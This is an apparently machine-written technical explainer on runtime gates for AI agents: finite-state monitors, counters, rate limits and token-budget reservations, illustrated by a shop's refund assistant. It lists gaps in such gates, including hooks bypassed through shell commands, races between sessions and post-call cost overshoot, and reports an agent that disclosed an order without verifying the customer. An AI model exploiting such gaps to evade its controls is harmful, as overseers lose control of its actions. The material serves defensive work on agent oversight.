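# Specifying permissible action sequences for AI agents with finite-state monitors, counter budgets and finite-trace temporal logic

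## Action traces, policies and eight example obligations

An AI agent is a large language model that acts through tools, which are functions that do things like look up a record, send an email or move money. A company that deploys an agent usually has rules for it, and many of those rules concern several actions together. For example, a customer-service agent might have to identify the customer before it opens an order, and might be limited to three refunds per session. Each action in a forbidden sequence can be acceptable alone, so software that enforces these rules needs some memory of earlier actions.

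These rules can be written in several notations that are precise enough for software to check them before each action runs. A finite-state monitor keeps one state out of a fixed finite set and updates it at every action. A counter budget limits a stored running total, such as calls made or money spent. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) expresses rules as formulas with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A rule that takes one line in one of these notations can be awkward or impossible to express in another. Comparing the notations requires a few definitions and a common set of examples.

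### The agent loop and the gate

An agent runs in a loop. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the task, the list of tools and the history so far. If the model's reply requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again. If the reply contains no call, the session ends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation of an agent that repairs failing tests in four turns. The agent runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and reports in the fourth. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the same loop as five formal rules named infer, invoke, execute, feedback and terminate.

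The model does not execute tool calls itself. It produces text that requests them, so other software can check each request before the call runs. A gate is software that receives each proposed action before it runs and allows or refuses it. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, checks even earlier, while the model is generating the call. In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer builds a gate as a "PreToolUse hook", a function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and a session identifier. The function can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or defer it so that the application can resume it later. After a denial, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

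Whether a gate works depends partly on implementation details. A hook that covers only the file-writing tools does not run when the model writes the same file through a shell command. If the hook crashes, the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure. If the hook exceeds its time limit, the toolkit blocks the call. When the conversation nears the model's size limit, the toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, so a gate that depends on history has to keep its own record. One turn can also contain several calls, some of which may run at the same time, so a rule that requires one call to come before another may have no clear order to check.

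*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on a policy engine for agents, explicitly assumes that every proposed call passes through the harness and the gate and that nothing can bypass them. Without this assumption, the record of calls is incomplete, and a rule about sequences can't be reliably checked against it.

### Why a check on single calls fails

Kamath and colleagues give a case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. A customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a digital camera and supplied an order number. The agent ran under DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model checks the agent's output against the policy. The agent immediately called `get_order_details` and then disclosed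 the order without confirming her identity.

Nothing is wrong with that call by itself. The agent is allowed to use the tool, and the same call with the same arguments would have been correct immediately after a successful lookup of the customer. A check that takes only the pending call as input, however closely it tests the arguments, receives identical input in the compliant and violating sessions, so it returns the same answer in both. If it allows the call, a stranger can read the order, and if it blocks the call, the agent can never read an order for anyone.

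Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe the same gap with an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Access control can take away the database or the email tool, but an agent that legitimately needs both can still leak data. Tiffany and colleagues consider the request to refund "the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to any account. The recipient and amount can't be fixed in advance, because the agent learns them only when it reads the transaction history.

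A check on `read_order` can enforce this rule by reading a flag that `verify` sets. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that some existing rule engines already keep this kind of state, and that with enough custom code such a rule can check a finite history. But the flag is memory, so the check no longer depends on a single call alone. One flag is enough to record that a customer has passed verification, but not how many dollars that customer has received today. The important question for each rule is therefore how much memory it needs, and what kind.

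### Traces, predicates and policies

An imaginary refund assistant for an online shop has seven actions. `verify` identifies the customer, `read_order` opens an order, `approve` gets a supervisor's sign-off for a refund, `refund` pays the money back, `confirm` shows the customer a notice of the refund in the chat, `send_email` sends a message, and `end` closes the session.

An action trace is the ordered list of actions that the agent has taken in a session, with their arguments and results. A short example is `verify(Ana)`, `read_order(17)`, `refund(17, $40)`. Definitions vary slightly. Kamath and colleagues also record in each entry the state of the tools' stored data just before the call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each action one position in the trace, records a tool's result in the entry for its call, and removes refused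 calls. These choices matter because a rule about every tenth action gives different verdicts if results or refused calls count as actions.

A predicate is a yes-or-no test on the current action and the stored session state, such as "this is a refund". Labelling turns a concrete action into the truth values of the predicates. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a supervisor's approval is already in the trace, the limit is $42, and the agent proposes a refund of $50. The predicate "this is a refund" is true and "the amount is at most $42" is false, so the gate refuses the call. In a second example, the trace is `verify(Ana)`, `read_order(17)` and the predicates are "this action verified a customer" and "this action reads an order". The labels are yes and no for the first action, then no and yes for the second. A monitor that works on the labels cannot recover details the predicates leave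 out, such as the customer's name and the order number.

A predicate on a result has no value until the tool has returned, so a gate deciding on `read_order(17)` may not yet have any indication that order 17 is confidential. It can use that fact from the next action on. Other predicates need facts that are not in the trace. In Agent-C's version of the verification rule, for example, the gate also queries the shop's data to check that the order belongs to the customer the agent identified.

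Xiao and colleagues compute all labels with deterministic tests. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that holds agents to written company procedures, uses a language model to label tool outputs written in ordinary prose. This covers more kinds of output, but when the model mislabels one, the record contains a false entry. Pattern matching can also produce wrong labels. Kekatos and colleagues searched tool names for words that suggest an approval, and found that the pattern "ack" also matched unrelated tools for the chat service Slack.

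A policy is the set of action traces that the rules permit. If the only rule is to verify before reading an order, then `verify, read_order` belongs to the set and `read_order, verify` does not. This definition is narrower than some. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), a paper on what software can enforce by watching a program run, defines a policy over sets of executions, because some rules about information leaks depend on what the program would have done in other runs. Kaptein and colleagues use policies that return a probability of violation instead of a verdict, which suits an organisation that tolerates some risk. For rules about the order, number and size of actions, a yes or no on one trace is enough.

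While a session is running, the gate has only part of the trace, and it must distinguish a permanent violation from one the agent can still repair. Kupferman and Vardi's *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* defines a bad prefix as a finite word all of whose extensions violate the property, so no continuation can make the trace compliant. If `read_order` comes before any `verify`, the trace is already a bad prefix, since a later `verify` does not undo the reading. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) gives a smaller example, a language containing only the infinite sequence of 0s and the infinite sequence of 1s, for which any word containing 01 or 10 is a bad prefix. The theory usually deals with infinite sequences like these, but agent sessions end, so Xiao and colleagues ask whether every finite extension violates the rule.

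A policy is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. An example is "No external email after a confidential record". If the order is confidential and the recipient is external, the trace `read_order, send_email` violates this policy at the email, and a gate can prevent the violation by refusing the email. Schneider proved that a mechanism that only watches actions and stops them can enforce only safety properties.

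A response obligation, by contrast, requires that some action be followed later by another. If each refund needs a confirmation, the trace `approve, refund` is not compliant if the session stops there, but it is not a bad prefix, because `confirm` may come next. Xiao and colleagues call such a requirement pending, since no finite prefix refutes it, and check it again when the session closes. Anand and colleagues treat the ending as an action called `done`, which their system blocks while any obligation is open. The refund assistant uses `end` for the same purpose. Nothing can follow `end`, so `refund, end` is a bad prefix and the gate can refuse `end`. If the connection drops after the refund, there is no `end` to refuse, and the customer gets no confirmation.

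### The eight obligations

The table lists the refund assistant's rules. Obligation 8 adds another action, `checkpoint`, which saves a copy of the session's record for later review.

| No. | Obligation | A trace that violates it | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify the customer before reading an order | `read_order, verify` | order |
| 2 | Send no external email after reading a confidential record | `read_order` (confidential), `send_email` (external) | order |
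| 3 | Make at most three refunds per session | four `refund` actions | count |
| 4 | Refund at most $500 per customer per day | $300 to Ana, then $250 to Ana on the same day | sum, identity, clock |
| 5 | Confirm every refund before the session ends | `refund, end` | order |
| 6 | Send at most ten emails in any 60 minutes | eleven emails within 50 minutes | count, clock |
| 7 | Refund only an order that itself has an approval | `approve(17), refund(18)` | order, identity |
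| 8 | Make every tenth action a checkpoint; checkpoints may also come elsewhere | ten actions, the tenth a refund | position |

Obligation 5 is the only response obligation. The other seven are safety properties, because each violation happens at an identifiable action. All eight concern tool names, arguments, results and times. Kekatos and colleagues put rules about the meaning of free text in a separate class, which this kind of monitoring cannot decide. This is true for all three notations. For example, a human or a language-model judge has to decide whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

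Obligations 1, 2 and 5 each require remembering only one fact about what has already happened. Obligation 2 closely resembles Schneider's example, in which a program may not send a message after it has read a file. Obligation 5 is ambiguous. If the assistant makes two refunds and then a single confirmation, both refunds count as confirmed under the simple reading. A stricter reading would require a separate confirmation for each refund, so the monitor would also have to track which refunds are still unconfirmed.

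Checking obligation 3 requires a counter that never has to go above three. Checking obligation 4 requires a daily dollar total for each customer, which must include refunds from other sessions. Two sessions on the same afternoon that each refund Ana $300 break the rule together, although neither trace does so alone, so the gate has to load her earlier total from outside the current session.

The gate needs timestamps to enforce obligation 6. Its limit over "any 60 minutes" is stricter than a limit per clock hour, which would allow ten emails at 10:55 and ten more at 11:05. Kekatos and colleagues replayed three public collections of recorded agent runs and found that the records never include timestamps and rarely include approvals. The runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, contain no approvals, so a rule of the form "no risky action without approval" fires at every risky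 action.

Obligation 7 requires approvals to be tied to particular orders. Anand and colleagues encounter the same requirement in a travel-booking procedure, where the agent must check the distance of a route before booking it, so a check on Toronto–Chicago does not count towards a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The size of the monitor's memory cannot be fixed in advance because the number of orders a session will involve is unknown.

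Obligation 8 requires every tenth action to be a checkpoint, so the gate must refuse anything else at positions 10, 20, 30 and so on. The assistant may also make checkpoints at any other time, so the gate has to keep track of the position rather than count from the last checkpoint.

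## Finite-state monitors

Obligations 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 each need only a small, fixed amount of memory to check, which a finite-state monitor can provide. The monitor's only memory is its current state, so that state must record everything about the past that still matters to the rule.

### The automaton and the gate's step

The underlying machine is a deterministic finite automaton, which reads symbols one at a time and moves to a next state after each. *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties* (Wilke, 1999) gives the standard definition: a finite alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function δ that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, and a set of final states. The automaton accepts a sequence if it is in a final state after reading the whole sequence.

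When the automaton monitors an agent, each input symbol is a valuation, meaning the truth values of all the predicates for one action. With *k* predicates, there are 2^*k* possible valuations. For a safety property, one state is a rejecting sink, and all the others, called live states, are final. The automaton enters the sink when the trace becomes a bad prefix, and it stays there. An equivalent form has no sink. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, leaves the transition function undefined for some pairs of state and action, and the monitor rejects any action that has no transition from the current state.

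The gate computes each step before the action runs. For a proposed action and a stored state *q*, it does the following:

1. Compute the action's valuation and the next state, δ(*q*, valuation).
2. If the next state is the sink, refuse the action and keep *q*.
3. Otherwise, allow the action and store the next state.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that, for a wider class of automata, a gate of this form keeps every trace within the policy and does not change traces that already comply.

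The gate should keep *q* after a refusal. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), which presents a monitoring framework for agents, separates attempted actions from completed ones. A monitor that reads attempts enters the sink at the first unapproved request and stays there, even though the gate stopped the request. A gate using this monitor then refuses every later call, including correct ones. Resetting the monitor after each refusal is also risky, because it can erase an approval or a revocation that later decisions depend on. If the gate keeps *q*, the stored state describes the actions that ran, and a separate audit log can record the attempt. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses the term "suppression automaton" for a gate that refuses a call and lets the run continue. A truncation automaton halts the run.

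A call can also fail after the gate has allowed it. The system in *Soteria* (2026) moves an agent through a finite-state plan and advances the plan only after the tool has executed. If the tool returns an error, the state stays the same and the model receives the error and tries again. The refund assistant's gate should treat `verify` the same way, since a failed lookup does not identify anyone. Soteria's plans are stricter than the shop's rules. Each plan state lists the available tools and the system rejects all others, whereas obligations 1 and 2 forbid a few calls and allow the rest.

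### Obligations 1 and 2 and their product

Obligation 1 uses the predicates "this action verified a customer" and "this action reads an order". Its live states are U, in which the agent has not verified anyone, and V, in which it has. The initial state is U.

| State | `verify` | `read_order` | any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | V | sink | U |
| V | V | V | V |

The table has three columns instead of four because no action both verifies a customer and reads an order. State V does not record which customer was verified, so after the agent verifies Ana, this monitor would also let it open Ben's order.

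Obligation 2 uses the predicates "this action reads a confidential order" and "this action sends an email outside the company". The monitor starts in state N, which means that nothing confidential has been read so far, and its other live state is C.

| State | confidential `read_order` | external `send_email` | any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | C | N | N |
| C | C | sink | C |

In this table, `read_order` never leads to the sink, so the gate can allow the call and then choose between N and C once the result shows whether the order is confidential.

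A single automaton, called the product, can enforce both rules. Its states are pairs with one state from each table, and both halves update at every action. If either half reaches the sink, the whole pair counts as the sink. There are four live pairs here, but the agent can never reach UC because it can't read a confidential order before verifying a customer.

| State | `verify` | ordinary `read_order` | confidential `read_order` | external `send_email` | any other action |
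|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | VN | sink | sink | UN | UN |
| VN | VN | VN | VC | VN | VN |
| VC | VC | VC | VC | sink | VC |

Suppose the agent proposes six actions, that order 17 is confidential, and that the courier works for another company.

| Step | Proposed action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_order(17)` | UN | refuse | UN |
| 2 | `verify(Ana)` | UN | allow | VN |
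| 3 | `send_email` to the courier | VN | allow | VN |
| 4 | `read_order(17)` | VN | allow | VC |
| 5 | `send_email` to the courier | VC | refuse | VC |
| 6 | `send_email` to a colleague | VC | allow | VC |

The agent proposes the same email at steps 3 and 5, and the same reading at steps 1 and 4. The decisions differ only because the stored state differs. The action trace contains four actions because two of the six proposed actions never ran.

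A gate doesn't have to build the product automaton. Schneider points out that several monitors in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, so each rule can have its own small automaton. However, an action must update either all the monitors or none of them. Suppose the agent proposes a refund, the monitor for obligation 3 counts it, and the monitor for obligation 7 then rejects it because the order has no approval. The session has now used one of its three refunds on a payment that was never made. *SpecGuard* (2026), a system that monitors conversations for attempts to talk a model into forbidden answers, avoids this problem by holding the model's reply in a private buffer while every automaton takes its step on a copy of the state. If no automaton reports a violation, the system commits the copies and releases the reply. It makes one transition per rule at each turn, so the work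 grows linearly with the number of rules.

### Owed confirmations and every tenth action

Under the simple reading of obligation 5, the monitor needs two live states, "clear" and "owing". A `refund` leads to "owing" from either state, and a `confirm` leads back to "clear". In "owing", `end` leads to the sink, so the gate prevents the session from closing. All other actions leave the state unchanged.

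Obligation 8 needs ten live states, numbered 0 to 9 by the count of completed actions modulo ten. From states 0 to 8, every action leads to the next state. From state 9, a `checkpoint` leads to state 0 and every other action leads to the sink.

Wilke calls a cycle like this a counter, meaning not a running total but a sequence of at least two distinct states in which the same string leads from each state to the next and from the last back to the first. For obligation 8, the string is a single `checkpoint` and the cycle has length ten. Wilke uses counters to test whether temporal logic can express a rule.

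The monitor also has to receive every action. Ferrando warns that when a monitor receives a filtered stream of events, any limit stated as a number of events counts only the events that pass the filter. If the harness forwarded only refunds and emails, the monitor for obligation 8 would require a checkpoint at every tenth refund or email, and a session full of order readings might never trigger one.

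### State counts for numeric limits

"At most *n* calls" needs *n* + 1 live states, one for each count from 0 to *n*, so Obligation 3 needs four. Two counts *i* < *j* ≤ *n* cannot share a state, because another *n* − *i* calls are allowed after *i* calls but exceed the limit after *j*. An automaton that merged the two counts would give the same answer in both cases, and one answer would be wrong.

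A single automaton that enforces several independent limits needs a live state for every combination of their counts. If another shop allows 5 refunds, 10 emails and 20 order readings per session, that takes 6 × 11 × 21 = 1,386 live states. Three separate monitors need only 6 + 11 + 21 = 38 in total, which is a good reason to run them side by side.

Limits on money make the automaton even larger. A $500 cap counted in cents needs 50,001 live states for a single customer on a single day. The automaton also needs the amount of each refund, and because predicates can only be true or false, the labelling would have to encode that amount in 16 binary digits. The table would contain about 1.25 billion allowed transitions, one for each combination of a total so far and a refund that still fits. Counting in whole dollars reduces the number of live states to 501, but each refund must then be rounded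 up to ensure that the total stays within the cap. A refund of $12.01 counts as $13, so the gate refuses some payments that the rule permits.

The state itself is small, since 16 bits can hold any number up to 50,000, but the written table grows large. For automata with too many states to draw, Schneider encodes the state in variables and describes the transitions with guarded commands, each of which pairs a condition with an update. A single command can express the same cap in a form a person can read: if the action is a refund and the total plus the amount is at most 50,000 cents, add the amount to the total.

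### Rules that no finite automaton can express

Suppose an agent can open any number of resources, such as files or locks, and may end the session only after closing all of them. No finite automaton can enforce this rule.

Suppose a finite automaton with *N* live states allowed exactly the sessions in which the agent closes every resource it opens. If the agent opens *N* resources in a row, the automaton is in a live state before the first opening and after each one. That makes *N* + 1 points but only *N* live states, so the automaton must be in the same state after *i* openings as after *j* openings, for some *i* < *j*. If the agent closes *i* resources after *i* openings and ends the session, it has complied, so the automaton allows this. The automaton must then also allow the agent to close *i* resources after *j* openings and end the session, although *j* − *i* resources are still open.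 This contradicts the assumption, so no such automaton exists. This is called a pumping argument because the openings between the two points return the automaton to the same state and could be repeated any number of times without changing the outcome.

Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, give a realistic example in which every function in a program must release each lock as many times as it acquired it. No finite-state machine can implement this rule, so they write it as a context-free grammar, which can match nested pairs. Counting is the only obstacle, since a regular expression is enough for a simpler version in which acquiring a resource several times has the same effect as acquiring it once.

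The stricter reading of obligation 5 has the same form, since each refund requires its own confirmation. If refunds were unlimited, no finite automaton could track how many were unconfirmed. Because the shop allows at most three refunds, the monitor only has to record how many the agent has made and how many of those are unconfirmed, which takes ten live states.

### Obligation 7: one approval per order

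With a fixed list of *k* orders, the monitor for obligation 7 must record which orders have approvals, so it needs a state for each of the 2^*k* possible sets. Twenty orders require more than a million states. Without a fixed list, no finite number of states is enough. If an automaton has *N* states and there are enough orders that 2^*k* is greater than *N*, two different sets of approvals lead to the same state. Some order is in only one of these sets, but the automaton will either accept a refund of that order in both cases or reject it in both.

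The labelling also fails if its only predicates are "this is an approval" and "this is a refund", because the traces `approve(17), refund(17)` and `approve(17), refund(18)` then have identical labels. Ferrando states the general condition that a monitor can be exact only if the rule gives the same answer for any two traces the monitor cannot distinguish. Kekatos and colleagues lose the same information in their most generic rules. One of their recorded runs calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Their labelling drops the arguments and reduces the run to an approval followed by a destructive action, so an approval to delete something else would also satisfy the rule. A predicate such as "this order has an approval" would distinguish the two refund traces, but another part of the gate would have to store the approved orders.

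One fix is to use a register automaton, which has finitely many states and a fixed number of registers. Each register can hold a value from an unlimited range, such as an order number. Transitions can compare a register with a value in the current action or store a new value. With one register, `approve(x)` stores x, and the gate allows `refund(y)` only if the register holds y. This works if the agent handles one order at a time. After `approve(17), approve(18)`, however, the register holds only 18, so the gate blocks a refund for order 17 even though a supervisor approved it. Adding registers lets the automaton track more approvals, but the same problem occurs once there are more pending approvals than registers.

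*Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (Grigore, Distefano and colleagues, 2012) lets an automaton be in several configurations at once, each with its own state and register contents. For obligation 7, each approval could start a configuration that holds its order number, and the gate would allow a refund if any configuration held the refund's order number. The number of configurations has no upper bound, so the paper's tool for Java programs lets the user set one. The tool looks for violations, so a bound can make it miss some. In the approval gate, a bound could instead make the gate refuse refunds that had an approval.

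The slowdown varies greatly between programs. With at most three configurations, the checks of Grigore and colleagues slowed one large test program, Eclipse, by a factor of 1.5 on average. For another, Xalan, a single rule raised the running time from 1.5 seconds to 425. Agents usually make far fewer tool calls per second than a Java program makes method calls, so speed is probably a smaller concern for them. Register automata are harder to analyze than finite automata, though. Software can decide whether a trace matches a register automaton, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two register automata describe the same policy. A developer who rewrites a rule that uses registers therefore can't always check automatically that its meaning is unchanged, as they could with finite automata.

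Roşu and Chen take a different approach called parametric monitoring. They split the trace into slices, one for each value of a parameter, and run a separate copy of an ordinary monitor on each slice. One of their examples is the rule that a server must authenticate each key before using it. In one trace, the slice for key 2 is `use, authenticate, use`, so the monitor reports a violation at the first `use`. The slice for key 3 is `authenticate, use, use`, which complies with the rule even though the full trace mixes events for both keys.

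Obligation 7 fits this method well. The monitor for one order has two live states, "no approval" and "approved", and a `refund` in "no approval" leads to the sink. After `approve(17)`, the copy for order 17 is in "approved" and the copy for order 18 is still in "no approval", so the gate blocks `refund(18)`. Each copy is finite, but total memory grows with the number of orders.

Actions without an order number, such as `end`, go to every copy. Giving each resource its own monitor also solves the problem of open resources, provided each call names its resource. Each monitor has the states "open" and "closed", and the gate blocks `end` while any copy is in "open". The pumping argument no longer applies, because the number of copies is unlimited.

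Slicing also has limits, because each slice has to be checked independently. Obligation 3 counts refunds across all orders, so it needs its own monitor on the whole trace. Grigore and colleagues give a harder example in which text from a web form must pass through a cleaning function before it reaches a sensitive operation. The program may join the text with other text any number of times, creating a new object each time. A register can be updated to follow this chain from object to object, but no fixed set of parameters covers a chain of unknown length. Ray notes that registers cannot count, so his automata also have a separate counter for each key.

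### Monitors that store only which actions occurred

Some rules need less information than an ordinary automaton can store. Fong studies shallow-history automata, whose state is the set of allowed actions that have occurred so far. The monitor permits or blocks the next action based only on this set, which doesn't record the order of actions or how often each occurred. With the refund assistant's eight tool names, there are at most 256 sets, however long the session is.

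Fong uses a policy that permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their prefixes to prove that these automata are strictly weaker than general ones. Under this policy, the monitor must allow *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba*. The stored set is the same after *ab* and *ba*, so the monitor must allow either action after each of them, and it accepts the forbidden sequence *abdc*.

Several established security policies still fit this restriction. The Chinese Wall policy stops a consultant who has seen one company's data from opening a competitor's, which a monitor can enforce by recording only the set of files already opened. In another of Fong's examples, the system classifies a program by what it has done. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and can no longer read the user's files.

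The table applies the same restriction to the refund assistant. Each entry in the set pairs a tool name with the facts the rule tests, such as whether an email is external.

| Obligation | Is the set enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | the set either contains `verify` or does not |
| 2 | yes | the set either contains a confidential reading or does not |
| 3 | no | one refund and three refunds leave the same set |
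| 4 | no | two equal refunds to Ana leave a single entry |
| 5 | no | `refund, confirm` and `confirm, refund` leave the same set |
| 6 | no | one email and ten emails leave the same set |
| 7 | yes, if entries include the order number | the set either contains `approve(17)` or does not |
| 8 | no | one reading and nine readings leave the same set |

A shallow-history automaton can enforce obligation 7, although no finite automaton can, because Fong allows infinitely many different actions and so does not limit the size of the set of past actions. This result depends on what counts as an action. Fong observes that if every action included its position in the trace, the set would contain the whole history, and a shallow-history automaton could enforce anything a general one can.

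Fong also defines a variant that can delete entries from the set, which is enough to enforce the simple reading of obligation 5. Each `refund` deletes `confirm` from the set, and the gate refuses `end` if the set contains `refund` without `confirm`. Deletion does not help with obligations 3 and 8, because in a session of only order readings the set is either empty or contains just `read_order`, and two possible sets cannot distinguish ten positions.

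## Cumulative budgets and rate limits

An automaton needs 50,001 live states to enforce a $500 cap counted in cents, but a counter budget can enforce it with one stored number. Each action has a cost *c* ≥ 0, and the stored number, *used*, starts at zero. The gate allows an action if *used* + *c* ≤ *limit*, and then adds *c* to *used*. Otherwise, it refuses the action and leaves *used* unchanged, so the total never exceeds the limit.

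### Session totals and per-customer totals

For obligation 3, each refund adds 1 to the counter, every other action adds 0, and the limit is 3. The gate blocks a fourth refund because 3 + 1 > 3.

Obligation 4 needs a per-key counter, with a separate total for each customer and date. The cost is the refund amount, and the limit is $500. When the agent proposes a refund, the gate looks up the total for that customer and date, starting from zero if there is none.

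| Proposed refund | Total before | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to Ana, Monday | $0 | allow | $300 |
| $250 to Ana, Monday | $300 | refuse | $300 |
| $250 to Ben, Monday | $0 | allow | $250 |
| $200 to Ana, Monday | $300 | allow | $500 |
| $250 to Ana, Tuesday | $0 | allow | $250 |

The refused $250 doesn't count, so Ana can still receive $200 on Monday. Which refunds go through depends on the order of the requests. If the $250 and the $200 had come first, the gate would have refused the $300.

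Every session has to use the same stored totals, and the gate has to work out the key itself. If it accepted whatever customer name the agent supplied, the agent could refund Ana $500 under her own name and more under a misspelled one. In *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that make cryptocurrency payments, the gate reads the recipient, amount and currency from the transaction it is about to sign, not from what the agent declared. AESP keeps a separate total for each currency and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with limits in two currencies can reach both.

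A refund must satisfy both obligations 3 and 4, so the gate tests both limits before it updates either counter. AESP instead approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. Under that rule, a new policy with a $100 daily limit does not restrain an agent that already has a $500 policy covering the same payments.

### Ten emails in any 60 minutes

Obligation 6 is a rate limit, and there are three common algorithms for rate limits. Only one of them enforces this obligation exactly.

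A fixed window keeps one counter and resets it at the start of each clock hour, so it can allow 20 emails within minutes around the turn of the hour. It can't allow more than 20 in any 60-minute period, because such a period overlaps at most two clock hours. A limit of five per clock hour would guarantee obligation 6, but the gate would then refuse the sixth email in a clock hour even when the rule permits it.

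A sliding log stores the time of each email. When the agent proposes an email, the gate deletes all timestamps that are at least 60 minutes old, allows the email if fewer than ten remain, and records the new time. After ten emails at 10:59, the gate refuses an eleventh at 11:00 and allows it at 11:59. This is exactly what obligation 6 requires, and the log never holds more than ten timestamps. A limit of a million requests would need a million timestamps, which is one reason to use an approximation that uses less memory. For a limit on money, the log also stores each amount and the gate adds up those that remain.

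A token bucket stores only its current number of tokens and the time of the last update. (These tokens are permits to act, not the units in which model providers measure text.) The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens per minute. Before each decision, the gate adds the tokens accrued since the last update and discards any above *B*. If the bucket holds at least one token, the gate removes one and allows the email.

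The agent can send at most *B* + *r*Δ emails in any interval of Δ minutes. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens when the interval starts and gains at most *r*Δ during it. Each email removes one token, and the level can't go below zero. With *B* = 10 and one token a minute, the limit is 10 + 60 = 70 emails in an hour, which an agent reaches by sending ten emails at once and then one every minute.

Other settings don't solve the problem. Obligation 6 permits ten emails at once, so *B* must be at least 10. The refill rate can then be at most one token an hour, because a faster rate would allow an eleventh email within the hour. After ten emails at noon, the bucket would hold at most one token at 1 p.m., when the rule permits ten more emails. A bucket suits a rule that limits the average rate and tolerates short bursts.

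| Algorithm | What it stores | Most emails in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 10 per clock hour | one count | 20 |
| Sliding log, 10 per 60 minutes | up to 10 timestamps | 10 |
| Token bucket, *B* = 10, one per minute | a level and a time | 70 |

Even an exact window limits only the total, which the agent can spend very quickly. AESP has rolling 24-hour and 7-day limits, a calendar-month limit, and optional operating hours. Wang concedes that an attacker who controls an agent could queue payments for when operating hours begin and spend the whole remaining daily budget within seconds. A second limit over a shorter period, such as $100 in any hour, would slow this down.

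### Costs known only after the call

The amount of a refund is one of the call's arguments, so the gate can read it before the call runs. But the price of a call to a language model depends on how much text the model generates. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, a framework of resource limits for agents, note that the number of tokens is known only when the call returns. A gate that adds the cost afterwards can block the next call, but not the one that breaks the limit. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, the monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000.

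The overshoot is at most the cost of the last call if calls run one at a time, but it can be the cost of all five if five run at once. This may not matter much for a large organisation. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway for language models, which handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day. The gateway checks the spending policy before it forwards a request, then prices the request and records the spending when the response ends.

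To keep a strict limit, the gate can reserve the most that a call could cost and settle the difference later:

1. Estimate an upper bound *m* on the cost of the call.
2. If *used* + *reserved* + *m* exceeds the limit, refuse the call. Otherwise, add *m* to *reserved*.
3. Run the call and read its actual cost *a*.
4. Subtract *m* from *reserved* and add *a* to *used*.

Suppose the limit is $1.00, the agent has used $0.60, and a call could cost up to $0.25. The gate reserves $0.25, bringing the committed total to $0.85. A second call of the same kind would raise the total to $1.10, so the gate refuses it. The first call turns out to cost $0.05, and settlement reduces the committed total to $0.65. If the agent proposes the second call again, the gate allows it because the total would be $0.90.

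This keeps spending within the limit as long as no call costs more than its estimate. Khan (2026) built such a system in *Token Budgets*, with a deliberately high default estimate. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Using exact token counts from the provider brings the ratio close to 1 but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

High estimates make the gate refuse calls that would have fit within the budget. In one trial, 40 tasks shared a limit of 5 cents. The gate allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused the other 18. Each call had reserved about 5.6 times what it cost, so the remaining 0.96 cents wasn't enough to start another one. Estimates can also be too low, because some models reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for this hidden text even though the caller's limit on output length doesn't cover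 it. Khan therefore recommends the provider's own controls as the main limit on spending for such models.

Khan also ran a task that retries in a loop under five existing setups with a spending limit of 2 cents. Three of them limited the number of steps, and two tracked money but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the spending limit in all 30 of their runs, while the reservation system never did. In another test, spending under step limits reached almost 14 times the spending limit, because a step has no fixed price. On tasks with a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did as well as the reservation system, so that system's success there wasn't due to being written in Rust.

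### Concurrent calls and sub-agents

Suppose two sessions each propose a $300 refund to Ana, who has received nothing today.

| Step | Session A | Session B | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | reads $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $300 fits, pays, writes $300 | | $300 |
| 4 | | $300 fits, pays, writes $300 | $300 |

Both checks pass against the same balance, and Ana receives $600. The stored total is also wrong, so the gate would allow her another $200.

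The remedy is to make the check and the reservation a single step that no other request can interrupt. AESP does this, and turns the reservation into a debit when it returns the signed transaction. In the example, session A would reserve $300 first, and session B's check would then fail because that $300 is already committed.

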